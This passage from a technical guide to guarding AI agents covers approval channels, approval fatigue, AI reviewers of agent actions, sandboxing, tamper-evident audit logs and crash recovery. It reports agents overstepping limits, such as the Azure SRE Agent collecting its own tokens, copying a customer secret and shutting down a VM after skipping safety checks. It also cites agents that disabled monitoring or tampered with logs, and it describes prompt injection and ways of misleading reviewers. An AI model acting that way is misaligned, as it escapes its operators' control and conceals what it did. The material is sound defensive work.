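More information clearly seems to help, but the benefit of organising it is less certain. After adjustment, the last prompt reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Each prompt had only 20 users, and even with the best one, users approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

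To show an action's overall effect, the guardian has to track which files and messages each new file came from. Hossain and colleagues' monitor did this and detected 89.2% of 120 violations. A guardian that monitors only some of the agent's file operations would presumably miss more.

### The approver's device and identity

Some agents ask for approval in their own chat. The agent then controls the wording of the question, and other people who can write in the chat may be able to answer it. The request should go through a channel that the agent can't write to. A window on the agent's computer can work if the guardian draws it and the agent can't cover it or click in it. ASU's gateway serves the request directly to the approver's phone.

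Kodathala and colleagues found no measurable difference between approving requests on a phone and approving them in a trusted window on the agent's machine. The two methods gave the same result in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed only because the phone version offered reusable approvals. But none of the simulated attacks took over the machine's display, so the tests couldn't have shown the phone's main advantage. A phone is worth using if the agent might gain control of the machine. It also suits agents in the cloud, whose approvers are already somewhere else.

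The passkey shows who answered. Its private key stays out of the agent's reach, and ASU requires the phone to verify its owner, typically with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, before signing. A one-time code is weaker because it doesn't identify the action it approves. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol for business transactions, says a text message alone usually isn't strong enough.

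Registration also needs protection, because the agent might otherwise register its own passkey and become an approver. ASU accepts a person's first passkey only with a one-time token that reaches them outside the agent's channels.

*Provable Authority* also requires the approver to have independent authority for the transaction, so a colleague who couldn't make a payment can't approve one for the agent. The approval covers only that transaction and doesn't change the agent's standing permissions. Microsoft has a similar rule for its Azure SRE Agent, which repairs cloud systems. If the agent lacks permission for an action, it can temporarily use a person's permissions, but only an administrator can authorise this.

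A passkey device signs the challenge without displaying it, so the approver has to trust the web page to show the action that matches. Kodathala and colleagues used an automated prover to confirm that ASU executes only actions a person has approved. Their proof assumes that the page shows the correct action, that only the rightful owner can register the first passkey, and that the approver relies on the gateway's summary, not the agent's explanation. The proof failed when they removed any one of these assumptions.

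### Approval fatigue

The least reliable assumption is that people read the summary. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and an earlier Anthropic post put the figure at 93%. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of Claude's proposed plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

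Anthropic also ran a controlled study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

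The testers weren't risking their own code, so developers may be more careful on real projects. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces these prompts. Still, the decline during a session is consistent with fatigue, and a developer can easily see 50 prompts in a day.

People did better in a smaller study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The participants, none of whom had a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the overreaching ones. They saw only 18 prompts each, and supervising the agent was their whole task.

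Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did so. The share was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who didn't, and the difference remained after the researchers allowed for how much each person used agents. The results rely on developers' own accounts of their habits, and they don't show that awareness causes carelessness.

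Many users avoid approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do to the user's files. Some reports involved both problems.

### Choosing what to ask about

If a guardian requests approval for every call, it uses up the approver's attention on harmless ones, but if it requests approval too rarely, it lets harmful calls through. Kodathala and colleagues simulated this trade-off with an approver who became more likely to approve with each prompt. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the gateway prompted for every action, 62% when it never prompted, and 31% when it prompted only about amounts and new payees. The ranking of these policies depended on how quickly the approver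 was assumed to tire, so the simulation can't identify the best one, but it does show how fewer prompts could be safer.

Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners' decisions depend on an action's risk and scope, whether it fits the task, and where the agent is running. A guardian can check some of these factors itself. ASU requests approval before the agent contacts a new recipient, spends more than a set amount or does something destructive. By default, it also requests approval after five changes or $200 of spending within ten minutes, so that an agent can't avoid the limit by dividing a large payment into small ones.

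A manipulated agent may also keep asking until the approver gives in. ASU allows one waiting request per session and three per user, and blocks the agent after three refusals. In tests with a simulated approver, these limits reduced the success rate of repeated requests from 100% to 45–60%. The lower rate depends on how often the researchers assumed the approver would make mistakes.

Most tools also let the user approve future actions of the same kind. Codex users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session (OpenAI, 2026). They can also write permanent rules, which are easy to make too broad. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff using Codex had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program it writes. By June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule allowing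 some shell commands, and many of these rules also covered a whole interpreter.

OpenAI recommends naming precise commands, such as `cargo test`, which runs a project's tests. ASU builds each reusable approval from an action the person has just approved. The approval fixes the recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses, lets the amount vary up to a cap, and can be used only a limited number of times. In the simulations, this reduced the success rate of attacks on a fairly attentive approver from 20% to zero, but raised it from 30% to 70% for a careless one, because one careless approval then covered later actions. Salerno and colleagues likewise warn that tools should not infer a lasting preference from repeated approvals, which may only reflect fatigue.

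Asking people to set rules in advance doesn't necessarily work either. Some of Yan's participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. They averaged 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for those who decided on every action, but blocked only about 40% of the actions that went too far. Of the 148 that weren't blocked, people had approved 133, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

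### An AI reviewer instead of a person

In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, which sends Codex's approval requests to a second AI agent. The name "guardian" still appears in its settings and source files, but Auto-review is a language model, not a guardian process. It gives the main agent no new standing permissions. The main agent still works in a sandbox, and the reviewer considers only actions that would otherwise need a person's approval.

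The reviewer gets the proposed action and a shortened transcript containing the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and results. It can also make read-only checks. It approves or refuses the action and gives a reason. Codex interrupts the agent's work after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. After a refusal, the user can approve one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer still examines the retry and can refuse it again.

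Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review, and the other 720 would have interrupted a user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of those 720 and refused seven. After the refusals, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. OpenAI says that sessions with Auto-review stop for a person about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval.

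In a separate sample from March 2026, Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI uses this figure to measure how rarely the reviewer gets in the way, and it is weak evidence about safety. To test safety, the researchers created examples of an overeager agent sending data to the wrong place, weakening security or doing something irreversible. Auto-review refused 90.3% of these. It also refused 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection attacks in three serious categories, and 90.2% when the researchers included less serious ones.

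Testers inside OpenAI found ways to mislead the reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues write that it "should not be treated as a guarantee of security". The reviewer never examines what the agent does inside the sandbox. A model deliberately hiding its intentions could also make a harmful request look harmless.

Claude Code's equivalent, auto mode, became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. In the study of 1,053 testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that a person had approved, while people stopped only six that it had allowed. Neither stopped the remaining 110. Requiring both to approve would have raised the number caught only from 937 to 943, and people would have had to answer a prompt for every command.

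Auto mode does less well on the mistakes agents make in practice. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. An earlier version missed about nine of them (17%), while blocking 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a request to "clean up" proposed code changes isn't permission to overwrite a project's history.

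Anthropic's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's comments or its tool results. Anthropic removes the comments so that the agent's justifications can't sway the reviewer, and the results because they may contain prompt injections. Including both made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions. Codex's reviewer receives some of this material, which gives it more context but exposes it to more text that an attacker could have written. In Kodathala and colleagues' tests, adding the agent's explanation barely affected models that also had an accurate summary, so the risk may depend on what else the reviewer receives.

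An independent firm, Trajectory Labs, compared the two products for Anthropic with 720 prompt-injection attempts per model. None succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, and 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The result is little evidence of how well Anthropic's reviewer works, because only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models without it. With no restrictions, 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, so Auto-review and the sandbox together cut successful attacks by more than two-thirds. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

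These results are good evidence for using AI reviewers instead of people who must answer dozens of prompts a day, but weaker evidence against having a person examine one important change. When Yan's participants reviewed every action, they blocked about 60% of overreach, slightly more than the 54% an AI reviewer blocked. A person can also know things that aren't in the transcript, such as whether anyone still needs a server. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

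### Permissions that need no reviewer

In OpenAI's snapshot, the sandbox settled 93% of actions without involving Auto-review. OpenAI advises users with too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox first. A precise limit isn't subject to fatigue or to persuasion by the agent.

Microsoft reached a similar conclusion after running Azure SRE Agent for a year. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Mehta and Agarwal, 2026) describes four failures, none of which involved an attacker. When its GitHub token expired, the agent arranged a new login and stored the resulting tokens itself. It sent a test image to a public text-recognition service because it had no tool for reading images. It found a customer's secret and copied it into its memory, with a note never to use it. It also shut down a virtual machine after only three of the five required safety checks, because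 the logging service had failed and the situation resembled an earlier one where shutting down had been safe.

Microsoft responded by moving the controls out of the agent's reach. The agent's code now runs in a small virtual machine that can contact only approved destinations. Tools receive placeholders instead of credentials, as with Anthropic's vault, but each placeholder works for only one tool call, one destination, one operation and one use. The image upload would now fail even if nobody noticed it, and the agent can no longer collect its own GitHub tokens in the same way. Microsoft is also testing a filter that removes secrets from tool results before the model reads them.

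Shutting down the virtual machine is a different problem, because the agent had permission to do it and sometimes should. Mehta and Agarwal say that in production the agent can currently read without approval, a person must approve every change, and deletions are blocked. Microsoft's documentation also describes an Autonomous mode for owners who have come to trust how the agent handles a particular kind of problem.

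Mehta and Agarwal consider approval for every change safe but too blunt, since restarting a test machine needs far less scrutiny than restarting one that customers depend on. They are building a separate guard that scores each action by what it does, what it affects, and whether the evidence for it is current. Low-risk actions would go ahead and the rest would wait for a person. The shutdown was missing two of its five checks, so it should have waited. But the agent had used a route that the approval policy in force at the time didn't cover, so the policy never intercepted the shutdown, and a better score wouldn't have changed that.

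## Keeping an append-only audit log

After an incident like the Azure shutdown, investigators need to know what the agent asked for, which rules applied and whether a person approved the request. The guardian should record this in an audit log that nobody can change unnoticed. The log is append-only, meaning the guardian adds entries at the end and never edits or removes old ones.

### What each entry should contain

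The table uses the example of an agent that asks to publish version 2.1 of the parser package.

| Field | Entry in this example | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | The coding agent, acting for its developer | Who made the request, and for whom |
| Token | The token's identifier and scope | What permission the agent had at the time |
| Arguments | The package's name and version, and a digest of its file | Exactly what the agent wanted to do |
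| Policy version | A digest of the policy | Which rules the guardian was applying |
| Decision | Held, because publishing needs approval | Why the guardian acted as it did |
| Approver | The person's name and their signature on the action | Who agreed, and to what |
| Outcome | The registry's response or error | Whether the action took effect |

Each entry also needs a sequence number and the time. The guardian should record refusals too, because a series of refused calls may be the first sign of a prompt injection. In Ganesan's design, the guardian records whether it refused a request because of its scope, its destination, a revoked key or the approver's refusal.

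Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose a fuller log entry that includes the call the model proposed, the command that actually ran, the text the approver saw, digests of the documents the agent had read, and the versions of the software involved. If another agent delegated the task, the entry also contains the digest of the matching entry in that agent's log, so an investigator can follow a request from one organisation to another.

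Separate, labelled fields make a log much easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a prompt injection in a synthetic log and then looked for one policy check. A text search returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search of the right field returned only the relevant entry. The researchers chose the queries themselves, and a mature audit product would probably have done better than their text search.

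Some actions are too frequent to record one by one. In one of Airlock's benchmark tasks, the agent made 236,000 file requests. Abdollahi and colleagues therefore designed Airlock to record every file that the agent creates, renames or deletes, but to summarise reads and writes in one entry per open file.

### What to leave out

The log should never contain passwords, API keys, private keys or usable tokens. More people usually read a log than have access to the guardian's keys, and nobody can remove a secret from an append-only log without disturbing the entries after it. The guardian should record a token's identifier instead of the token itself. CapSeal's broker records the structure of a request, the policy decision and some facts about the response, but not the credential (Jin and colleagues).

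A guardian can search each entry for the keys it holds, but it won't detect every secret in the agent's arguments. An email body might contain a password that the agent found in a document. For free text like this, the guardian can log a digest and keep an encrypted copy of the text elsewhere.

A plain digest doesn't hide a value that is easy to guess. Someone could hash every possible phone number and look for a match. An HMAC prevents this as long as its key stays secret.

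Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content of each entry under its own key. An auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand gets only those three keys. After decrypting an entry, the auditor hashes it and compares the result with the digest in the log to check that the owner hasn't substituted different content.

The logs also leave out the model's reasoning. It varies between providers and versions, it can contain private information, and a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. Without the reasoning, the logs show what the agent tried to do but often not why.

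### Why the guardian writes it

An agent that wrote its own log could leave out a harmful action or describe it as something else. Abdollahi and colleagues cite audits that found some agents had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs. An honest agent can also be wrong about what it did. The guardian sends the request and receives the response, so it can record both directly.

A guardian can't directly record actions that don't pass through it. In Ganesan's design, the agent's software may report local actions such as file edits, but the log labels those entries as coming from that software. Airlock's guardian records both the connections the agent requests and the ones that actually leave the machine.

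### The hash chain

In a hash chain, each entry's digest also depends on the digest before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns data of any length into a 32-byte digest. The chain starts from a fixed value, h₀. The latest digest is called the chain head.

The following example uses invented four-character digests.

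| i | Entry | hᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent asks to publish parser 2.1, and the guardian holds the request | 3fa1 |
| 2 | Mara approves it | c07e |
| 3 | The registry accepts parser 2.1 | 88d2 |

Suppose someone changes entry 2 to say that Omar approved the request. A checker computes H(3fa1 ‖ new entry 2) and gets 5b96, which doesn't match the stored c07e. If the same person also replaces c07e with 5b96, the mismatch moves to entry 3, because H(5b96 ‖ entry 3) isn't 88d2.

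Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, includes a checker that recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first break. It distinguishes a missing sequence number, a wrong link to the previous entry and a change in the entry itself.

As with approvals, the guardian has to write every entry in a fixed format. Bindschaedler and colleagues use CBOR, a binary format whose strict version avoids JSON's ambiguities over numbers, field order and text.

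Chaining log entries adds very little time or storage. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' Python prototype, writing a chained entry took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for an ordinary JSON log. Each chained entry took up 477 bytes instead of 272, almost entirely because it had more fields.

### What a hash chain misses

The calculation uses no secret, so anyone who can write to the log can repeat it. In the example, the person who changed entry 2 could also replace 88d2, and the whole chain would then pass the check. In a longer log, they would have to recompute every digest after the edit, which a computer can do quickly.

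Removing the latest entries is even easier. If someone deletes entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions. The hash chain revealed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only those at the last entry. It revealed none of the ten forks, in which a log has two versions with a shared beginning, so its owner can show different histories to different people. The edits apparently left the later digests unchanged, so the 90% detection rate applies to an attacker who doesn't recompute them. If the attacker did, the chain alone would reveal nothing.

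### Keys that the guardian erases

One remedy is to add a secret to the calculation and then destroy it. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), designed such a log for machines that an attacker might eventually take over. The logging machine, here the guardian, shares a starting key, A₁, with a separate trusted machine. For each entry, the guardian takes three steps, shown here in slightly simplified form:

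1. It computes the chain digest hᵢ.
2. It computes a tag, HMAC(Aᵢ, hᵢ), and saves it with the entry.
3. It computes the next key, Aᵢ₊₁ = H(Aᵢ), and erases Aᵢ.

Suppose an attacker takes over the guardian after entry 500 and finds A₅₀₁, which is enough to write convincing new entries. Altering entry 480 would require A₄₈₀, and nobody can feasibly run the hash function backwards to get it. The trusted machine still has A₁, so it can recompute every key and check every tag.

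The attacker can delete entries 481 to 500 but can't write replacements. The attacker also can't make the log appear to end at entry 480, because the guardian finishes each log with a closing entry that needs the right key. A crash can also leave a log without a closing entry, so a missing one should be investigated but doesn't prove tampering.

A leftover copy of an old key, in a backup or in swap, would let an attacker compute all the keys after it.

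As with aiAuthZ's signed messages, anyone who can check these tags can also forge them. Ganesan's Agent Authenticator would avoid this by signing entries with a private key, which the guardian would replace at regular intervals. An attacker who stole the current key could still re-sign altered entries from the current interval, so shorter intervals give better protection.

### Merkle trees

To check one entry in a hash chain, an auditor has to work through all the entries that follow it. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. The guardian hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one digest, called the root, remains. Like a chain head, the root depends on every entry.

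Suppose the log has eight entries and an auditor wants to confirm that it contains entry 3. The guardian provides three hashes: one for entry 4, one covering entries 1 and 2, and one covering entries 5 to 8. The auditor combines them with the hash of entry 3 and compares the result with the root.

Each additional level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Nineteen levels hold 524,288 entries and 20 levels hold 1,048,576, so a proof for one entry among 1,000,000 needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. In a hash chain, the same proof would need about 500,000 hashes on average, or 16 megabytes.

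Measurements agree with this calculation. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports proofs of 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, for a log of 10,000 agent actions. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reports a proof of about 3 kilobytes for one entry among 80 million, compared with 800 megabytes for a hash chain. That proof contains more than the 27 hashes on the entry's own path, partly because it also includes a path to the latest entry.

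A Merkle tree can also show that entries have only been added to a log, not changed or removed. Suppose an auditor has the root from when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. The guardian provides one hash, covering entries 5 to 8. If combining it with the old root gives the new root, the first four entries haven't changed. Other log lengths work the same way but need a few more hashes.

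Certificate Transparency uses both kinds of proof in its public logs of the certificates that identify websites. Zhang's program, PunkGo, uses the same tree structure to log the actions of agents on a user's own computer.

Crosby and Wallach stress that the proofs work only if somebody asks for them. If the log's owner knows that nobody will check a particular root, the owner can tamper with the entries it covers. Auditors also have to compare the roots they receive, or the owner could show each of them a different log.

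Zhang acknowledges that someone with administrator rights could stop PunkGo, change the stored entries and rebuild the tree. Bindschaedler and colleagues found that their Merkle tree caught edits and deletions at the last entry that the chain had missed, but an attacker who rebuilt the tree would presumably have escaped detection. For a guardian that serves one developer, a hash chain is probably enough, because a checker can read the whole log. A tree is more useful when the log is long or outsiders need to check individual entries. Either way, somebody else needs a copy of the chain head or tree root.

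### Copies of the chain head

The guardian can regularly send a copy of its chain head to a place that an attacker on the guardian's machine can't alter. A checker later recomputes the chain up to that point and compares the result with the copy. This reveals any edit or deletion among the earlier entries, even if the attacker recomputed the whole chain. It doesn't protect entries written since the last copy.

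aiAuthZ can provide its current chain head for the operator to store elsewhere, for instance in cloud storage that refuses to change or delete a file. CapSeal's prototype leaves outside copies for later work. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the organisation running the agent also controls the log, outsiders still have to trust that organisation. The same applies to copies of the chain head that it keeps for itself.

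| Where the copy goes | Who has to be reliable | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A transparency service | The service's operator, although auditors can check its log | Recent entries are exposed until the next registration |
| A cloud ledger, as in Airlock | The ledger's provider | Each new secure connection has to wait for the ledger |
| Every service the agent calls, as in the Agent Authenticator | At least one service that keeps its copy | Services have to store the copies and produce them later |
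| A public blockchain | No single company, but the network has to stay available | Fees, and more software to maintain |

A transparency service registers signed statements in a public log and returns a receipt for each. Ganesan proposes that the guardian periodically register its chain head with such a service. If the service later denied having the chain head or showed a different one, the receipt would prove which one the guardian had registered.

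Airlock uses Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but doesn't change or remove old ones. Every two seconds by default, the guardian sends it a chain head, a Merkle root and as many of the latest records as fit into 8 kibibytes. Even when nothing happens, the guardian adds a record every ten seconds, so an auditor can tell an idle agent from a log that has stopped.

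File requests don't wait for the ledger, but a new HTTPS connection does, because the guardian can't undo it afterwards. The wait added an average of 259 milliseconds per connection and 3.8 seconds per benchmark task, which raised average task time by a further 4%, to 95.0 seconds. An attacker who took over the guardian's machine could hide at most the last few seconds of file accesses, unencrypted web requests and internet address lookups.

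The Agent Authenticator would also include the current chain head in every login statement it signs. When the agent logs in to a package registry, for example, the registry would receive a copy without any extra message. To hide a change to an old entry, an attacker would need every service that had received a later chain head to lose or alter its copy. This is appealing because the services belong to different organisations with little reason to cooperate in a cover-up. But like the rest of Ganesan's design, it is untested and depends on services changing their software.

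Bindschaedler and colleagues put one 32-byte digest on a blockchain for each batch of entries. They estimate that 100,000 entries in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At one entry a second, up to 100 seconds of entries would not yet be protected at any time. Batches of ten would reduce this to ten seconds and raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95.

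They think a blockchain is worthwhile mainly when organisations in a dispute haven't agreed in advance on a neutral party. For internal audits, they think a hash chain in write-once storage is enough. This seems right, although they didn't test the alternatives.

Several guardians can also protect one another's logs. Schneier and Kelsey describe a scheme in which one machine sends its chain head to another, which records it and returns its own. An attacker who later rewrote one log would also have to alter the other to hide the change. A company could do this without an outside service, but its administrators might control all the machines.

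### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof logs

Hash chains, erased keys and Merkle trees make a log tamper-evident, meaning that changes to it can be detected, but they don't make it tamper-proof, meaning that nobody can change it. Schneier and Kelsey point out that cryptography can't stop someone from deleting a file, and that preventing deletion takes write-once hardware or a paper printout.

Ganesan calls the Agent Authenticator's records tamper-evident because an administrator who stops the guardian also stops its regular signed signal, which leaves a visible gap.

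Abdollahi and colleagues call Airlock's log tamper-proof. That is fair for the records in the cloud ledger, if the ledger works as Microsoft promises, but not for the copy on the guardian's machine. If an attacker deletes that copy, any records that didn't fit into the ledger are lost, though the ledger still shows how many there were and which sandbox they belonged to.

Even a tamper-proof log can contain false entries, because an attacker who controls the guardian can make it record anything. Schneier and Kelsey warn that a careful intruder might log a fake attack hours after the real one, so that investigators trust the entries made in between.

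### Deleting personal data

An audit log can contain names, email addresses and private messages, which privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may require its owner to delete. Other rules require owners to keep logs, and Zhang notes that the EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for high-risk systems. Deleting a whole entry would also break a hash chain.

aiAuthZ avoids this by storing the private content separately from the fields that the chain protects. Each row contains the decision, a digest of the content and, in other columns, the encrypted content itself. The row's own digest covers the decision and the content's digest but not the encrypted columns. When the retention period ends, the gateway takes three steps:

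1. It clears the encrypted columns.
2. It marks the row as redacted.
3. It adds a new entry to the chain saying that it has done so.

The row remains, so the chain still passes its check. An investigator could see that the gateway blocked an agent from sending an email on a certain date, but not what the email said.

Some personal data may remain after erasure. The remaining fields can identify a user, and someone can use the digest to confirm a guess about short or predictable content. Backups may also contain the encrypted columns. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether this kind of erasure satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, how long the owner keeps the data, and how easily someone could link the remaining details to a person.

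Destroying the decryption key makes every copy of the content unreadable, including backups. This is harder in Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, which derives each entry's key from a key for the whole batch. The guardian could derive a deleted key again, so it would have to replace the batch key and the master secret that the batch key comes from. If each entry had its own random key, the guardian could destroy one without affecting the others.

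Crosby and Wallach describe a way to remove whole entries from a Merkle tree. The guardian marks the entries it must keep, and a branch is marked if it contains a marked entry. The owner can then replace any unmarked branch with its hash. The root is calculated partly from these marks, so an auditor can confirm that the owner hasn't removed a marked entry.

Outside copies can also limit what the owner can delete later. A chain head reveals almost nothing about the log entries, but Airlock sends the records themselves to its ledger, including file names and the addresses the agent contacted. The ledger copy preserves evidence if an attacker deletes the local log, but if a file name contains a patient's name, the owner can't remove it from the ledger.

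## One request from start to finish, and recovery after a crash

Suppose that at 10:00 a coding agent asks to publish version 2.1 of the parser package, and Mara, the approver, doesn't see the request until 10:40. The table shows how the request moves through the guardian.

| Time | Step | Why it comes at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent sends the call, and the guardian saves its own copy with a digest of the package file | Every later step uses this copy, which the agent can't change |
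| 10:00 | The guardian gets the caller's user account from the kernel | It can drop a stranger's call before doing any expensive work |
| 10:00 | It checks the token | A call without valid permission never reaches a person |
| 10:00 | It applies the policy, which requires approval | Mara sees only the calls that need her decision |
| 10:40 | Mara approves the saved call | Nothing has happened yet, so a refusal would leave nothing to undo |
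| 10:40 | The guardian repeats the token and policy checks, marks the approval as used and writes an opening log entry | If the guardian crashes during the next step, the entry shows that the action may have happened |
| 10:40 | It uses the publishing key to send the request to the registry | The key stays idle until every check has passed |
| 10:41 | The registry replies that it has accepted parser 2.1 | The guardian has the outcome, but only in memory |
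| 10:41 | The guardian writes a closing log entry, then passes the result to the agent | The agent doesn't build on a result that a crash could still erase from the guardian's records |

The guardian also logs the hold and Mara's answer, but recovery depends mainly on the opening and closing entries. CapSeal's broker, as Jin and colleagues describe it, logs each use of a key after the action. If the broker crashed after the action but before logging it, the log would show that the agent had received permission but not that it had used it.

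### Checking again after the wait

If the token has merely expired by 10:40, the guardian can get a new one, provided the user's permission still stands. If the token's owner has revoked it, the guardian should refuse the call even though Mara approved it. If an administrator has changed the policy to require two approvers, the call has to go back on hold. In Kodathala's aiAuthZ, the user's signed message may also expire during the wait.

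The guardian should repeat these checks, mark the approval as used and write the opening entry in a single database transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. If it wrote the entry first and marked the approval in a separate step, a crash between the two would leave the approval looking unused, and a second request could use it again.

*Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested agent frameworks that pause a run for approval and continue it later. An approval could not be reused when resume requests arrived one after another, but it could when several processes resumed the same run at once. In 36 of 40 test configurations, every process carried out the approved action. The fix was to make each process claim the approval in a shared database before running anything, so one process continued and the others stopped.

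KedgeFlow, a prototype guardian for agents that manage company infrastructure, makes such a claim before it obtains the credential for the outside service. It then checks the policy again before sending the request. If that check fails, the permission still counts as used, and somebody has to issue a new one. He and Yu (2026), in *KedgeFlow*, made 6,560 simultaneous attempts to claim 82 permissions, and exactly one attempt succeeded for each permission. The test ran on one computer and stopped before contacting any outside service.

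A used approval also has to stay used when somebody restores an earlier state. Many agent programs save checkpoints to go back to after a mistake. *ACRFence* (2026) reports that restoring a checkpoint led the agent to repeat an action in all ten trials, compared with none of ten without a restore. The guardian's records should therefore be separate from the agent's checkpoints. Restoring the guardian's own database from a backup can also cause repeated actions, because approvals used since the backup look unused again. After such a restore, the guardian should cancel every outstanding approval and compare its log with the latest outside copy of the chain head to detect missing entries.

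### What a crash leaves behind

| When the guardian stops | What its records show | What happened at the registry |
|---|---|---|
| Before the opening entry | An unused approval | Nothing |
| After the opening entry, before sending | An opening entry | Nothing |
| After sending, before the reply | An opening entry | It may have published the package |
| After the reply, before the closing entry | An opening entry | It published the package or returned an error |
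| After the closing entry | Both entries | Whatever the closing entry says |

The three middle cases leave identical records, so the guardian has to treat all three as unknown. It could save another record just before sending, but He and Yu warn that a record marked "not yet sent" doesn't prove that nothing will happen, because another process may still be about to send the request.

A blind retry, made without checking whether the first attempt succeeded, is sometimes harmless. Many package registries reject a version number they already have, so a second attempt to publish parser 2.1 would fail. But an agent that sees only the error might conclude that 2.1 was never published and release the same code as 2.2. A payment service has no version number to check, so a blind retry could charge the customer twice.

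The first entry is an intent record, which describes what the guardian is about to do so that it can find unfinished work after a restart. The guardian must write this entry to disk before sending the request, because a power cut would erase an entry still in memory.

To measure what such records contribute, Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, built a program that carries out agents' tool calls and crashed it at chosen points. Xu used a separate record to count the actions that actually took place at the target. The full version of the program kept intent records, gave each action a fixed identifier and looked up uncertain results after a restart. After crashes and repeated requests, it duplicated none of 200 actions, while each of three simpler versions duplicated 117.

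When Xu removed the intent records and related features, none of the 170 actions had a final entry, although the target had carried them all out. When Xu kept those features but removed the lookup, no action happened twice, yet the outcome remained unknown after all 100 crashes that followed an action. Preventing duplicates is therefore separate from finding out what happened. The tests used only 24 underlying cases and a target that Xu had built to cooperate. The perfect scores show that the mechanisms work together, but not how often they would succeed with real services.

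### Identifiers that make a retry harmless

An operation identifier, often called an idempotency key, is a non-secret value that the guardian sends with a request and any retries. A service that supports these identifiers carries out the operation at most once and answers a repeat with the original result. If the first payment request is slow and arrives after the retry, the service recognises the identifier and doesn't pay again.

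*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine language models on tasks such as billing customers and announcing releases, using six simulated services. When a service had acted but its reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they looked up the result before retrying. When the first request was still on its way, the same models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. The lookup found nothing because the request had not yet taken effect, so the model tried again and both requests went through.

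Waiting before the lookup helps only if there is a known limit on how late a request can arrive. In a test with delays from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour before checking produced the right result exactly once in 84% of runs. Offering identifiers on every request that needed them raised this to 92%, with no added wait. Across the wider set of faults, identifiers reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original identifier after a delayed request caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when the agent left the identifier off the first attempt or changed it for the retry.

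The guardian should therefore choose the identifier. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) had a small model label its own operations in 17 trials. The labels didn't measurably reduce harm because the model gave the same operation a new label each time it rewrote its code. They also considered calculating the identifier from the call's contents, which would have caught many duplicates but also blocked legitimate repeats, such as adding a product to a shopping cart again after clearing it.

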